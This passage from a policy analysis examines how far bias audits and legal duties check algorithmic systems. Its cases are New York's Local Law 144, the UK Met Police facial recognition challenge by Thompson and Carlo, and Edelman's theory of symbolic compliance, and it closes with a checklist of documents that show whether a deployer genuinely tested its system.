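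Since the audit, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the FTC sued Rite Aid. It also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. However, as of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144.

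### What a lawsuit can establish

When a claimant sues a public authority under the PSED, the court can examine the authority's records in detail, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*. But the court decides only the issues the claimant raises.

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says they held him for more than 20 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. He and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, challenged the live facial recognition policy that the force adopted that September.

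The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, in breach of their rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The judges found that the policy set clear enough limits. It allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security, such as at major events, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

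Thompson and Carlo did not claim that the force had breached the PSED, so the court did not decide whether the force had done enough to check its software for bias. The judges said that, on the arguments and evidence before them, they were not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful. Nobody had asked the court to examine the software, though a police force could easily quote the judges' statement as if the court had cleared it.

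Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who wrote about the judgment, list other matters the judgment left open. The Metropolitan Police relies on the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of its software, which found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. The claimants did not dispute the laboratory's method or results. The police also delete each watchlist after use, so nobody can check how the force chose the people on it or whether the cameras missed some groups more than others. Deletion protects those people's privacy, but the force could first record how many people of each sex and ethnicity were on the list.

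The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the court that deployments had identified an average of 0.06% of the people on the watchlist. For a list of 15,000, that is nine people. In a case about the public sector equality duty, a court would want to know that the force had weighed this benefit against the risk of stopping the wrong people. Here, the judges said it was not for them to decide whether this was an effective style of policing. They also refused to admit expert reports on how widely and effectively the force could use the cameras, because the reports did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful.

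The force would probably have defended a PSED claim better than South Wales Police did, because it had an independent test and used the results. A claimant could still have argued that the force made the enquiry late, since the laboratory recorded its video at deployments already under way in 2022. She could also have asked what the force had since done to check its error rates on real streets, with watchlists of 10,000 to 17,000 people.

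Local Government Lawyer reported that both claimants planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal. There seems to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026. An appeal on the same grounds would not settle the question about bias.

Lawsuits can change what an authority does even when the claimant loses. After Thompson and Carlo began their case, the force reviewed its policy and stopped putting several broad categories of people on watchlists, including "associates" of those already listed. It also paid Thompson a settlement. This account comes from Big Brother Watch, which has an interest in presenting the case as a success. Neither the policy change nor the settlement required the force to do another test.

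### Whether procedures replace investigation

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of how American employers responded to civil rights law, set out in her 2016 book *Working Law*, predicts much of this. Congress banned discrimination at work without explaining exactly what employers had to do about it. Employers responded with visible measures, such as written policies, complaints procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these from company to company until every respectable employer seemed to need them. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, often without asking whether they worked, so the law came to require roughly what employers had already chosen to build.

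Edelman called such procedures *symbolic*, meaning that they signalled compliance whether or not they achieved anything. She and four colleagues analysed about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to these procedures more often over time.

There is also evidence that procedures can matter. In 2006, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined how diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades were related to the share of managers who were women or Black. Training and performance evaluations for managers did little. Making a person or committee responsible for the results had the broadest effect, and some other programmes worked better where an employer had done this.

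Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found something similar in privacy law when they interviewed corporate privacy officers in five countries for their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*. The officers had the most influence in Germany and the United States, where the law left companies a lot of freedom but regulators were active. A vague duty gave the officers an argument for being included when managers made decisions. Privacy officers may exaggerate their own importance, though. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later interviewed engineers and others who design products, and found that little of the officers' concern for privacy reached them.

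New York's experience mostly supports Edelman's theory, although the theory is about vague laws and Local Law 144 is very precise about what to calculate. The law is vague about who must do the calculation, however, and employers have used that vagueness. The department also accepted nearly all the audits it reviewed, much as the judges Edelman studied accepted written policies.

The British record is more mixed. The race equality schemes of the 2000s fit her theory well. So does the Divisional Court's decision in *Bridges*, where the court found the police's procedures reassuring. But the Court of Appeal held that those procedures were no substitute for making enquiries. Judges can recognise that a procedure is merely symbolic if a claimant makes this the central issue. Thompson and Carlo did not make it central to their case.

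Essex Police commissioned a test and later paused its cameras without a court order. This is the best evidence that a process duty can give people inside an organisation real influence. An official who wanted the test could point out that another force had lost in court for not doing one. A recruiter in New York who wants a proper audit of her company's tool has no such case to show her boss. That may explain the difference between Essex and New York better than the wording of the two laws does.

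The police chiefs who raised the threshold for searches of the national database, then lowered it a month later, fall somewhere in between. People worried about bias had enough influence to get the threshold raised but not to keep it there.

### Signs of a real investigation

A regulator, judge or journalist can seldom repeat a deployer's test, but can ask for documents that are hard to produce without having done one:

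| Question | What to ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deployer test the system before using it? | The dated report, and the date of the first real decision | A statement that somebody wrote after a lawsuit began |
| Did it test on its own data, or in its own conditions? | The number of its own applicants, claimants or passers-by in the test, with the version and threshold | The supplier's pooled figures, or results for another product |
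| Was the tester free to report a bad result? | The contract, and the tester's other reports | A contract that let the deployer approve the report |
| Could the system have failed? | The result that would have counted as bad, and the number of people in each group | "We found no evidence of bias" |
| Did the deployer publish the result? | The full figures, and a list of any tests it did not publish | A summary that leaves out the size of each group |
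| Did anything change? | The settings, version and staff instructions before and after | A promise to keep the matter under review |

Test dates are the easiest to check. A late test is still useful, but it cannot help the people the system scored or scanned before the test. The investigator should also check which version of the system the deployer tested.

A deployer can't always test on its own data. A police force, for example, may have to test its system on volunteers in its own streets instead. But an employer with 5,000 recorded applicants has no such excuse for relying entirely on other companies' figures.

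An auditor's independence is hard to judge. Even in New York, where the law requires an independent auditor, the client chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Internal staff can sometimes be more candid. The Department for Work and Pensions' own analysis found disparities in its fraud model, while Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that had never failed a tool in its published reports. It therefore helps to ask whether the tester has ever reported unfavorable findings to a client, and what happened next.

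The most revealing question is whether the system could have failed the test, and outsiders can often answer it with a little arithmetic. Suppose the system in the earlier example truly recognises 60% of one group and 45% of another. A test with 60 people from each group has only about a 38% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, while a test with 200 from each has about an 86% chance. A deployer that used the smaller test would probably find no significant difference, despite the large gap. The test should be able to detect any gap the deployer would consider unacceptable. If the deployer never decided how large a gap that would be, it probably wasn't planning to act on the result.

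Some tests were almost certain to produce a pass, however large they were. Examples are the audit that used randomly generated scores and the South Wales review that counted alerts but not passers-by.

Publication is useful evidence but easy to misread, because a deployer that publishes a good audit may have withheld bad ones. In New York, the regulator could check for this by asking the few audit firms for a list of the audits they have completed and comparing it with what employers have posted. If an employer paid for an audit of a covered tool, kept using the tool and posted nothing, the regulator would have a strong case without needing a complaint. The regulator might need new legal powers if the auditors refused to cooperate. Journalists can't compel anyone to answer, but they can search web archives for audits that have been removed and use freedom of information law to request unpublished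 tests from public bodies.

A change after the test is strong evidence that somebody read the results. The lack of a change is weaker evidence that nobody did, since a good test of a fair system will find nothing to fix. But if an organisation has assessed 50 systems and never delayed, altered or rejected one, either the systems were all unusually good or the assessments aren't affecting its decisions. The investigator should also check again a few months later, because a deployer can quietly undo a change, as the police chiefs did.
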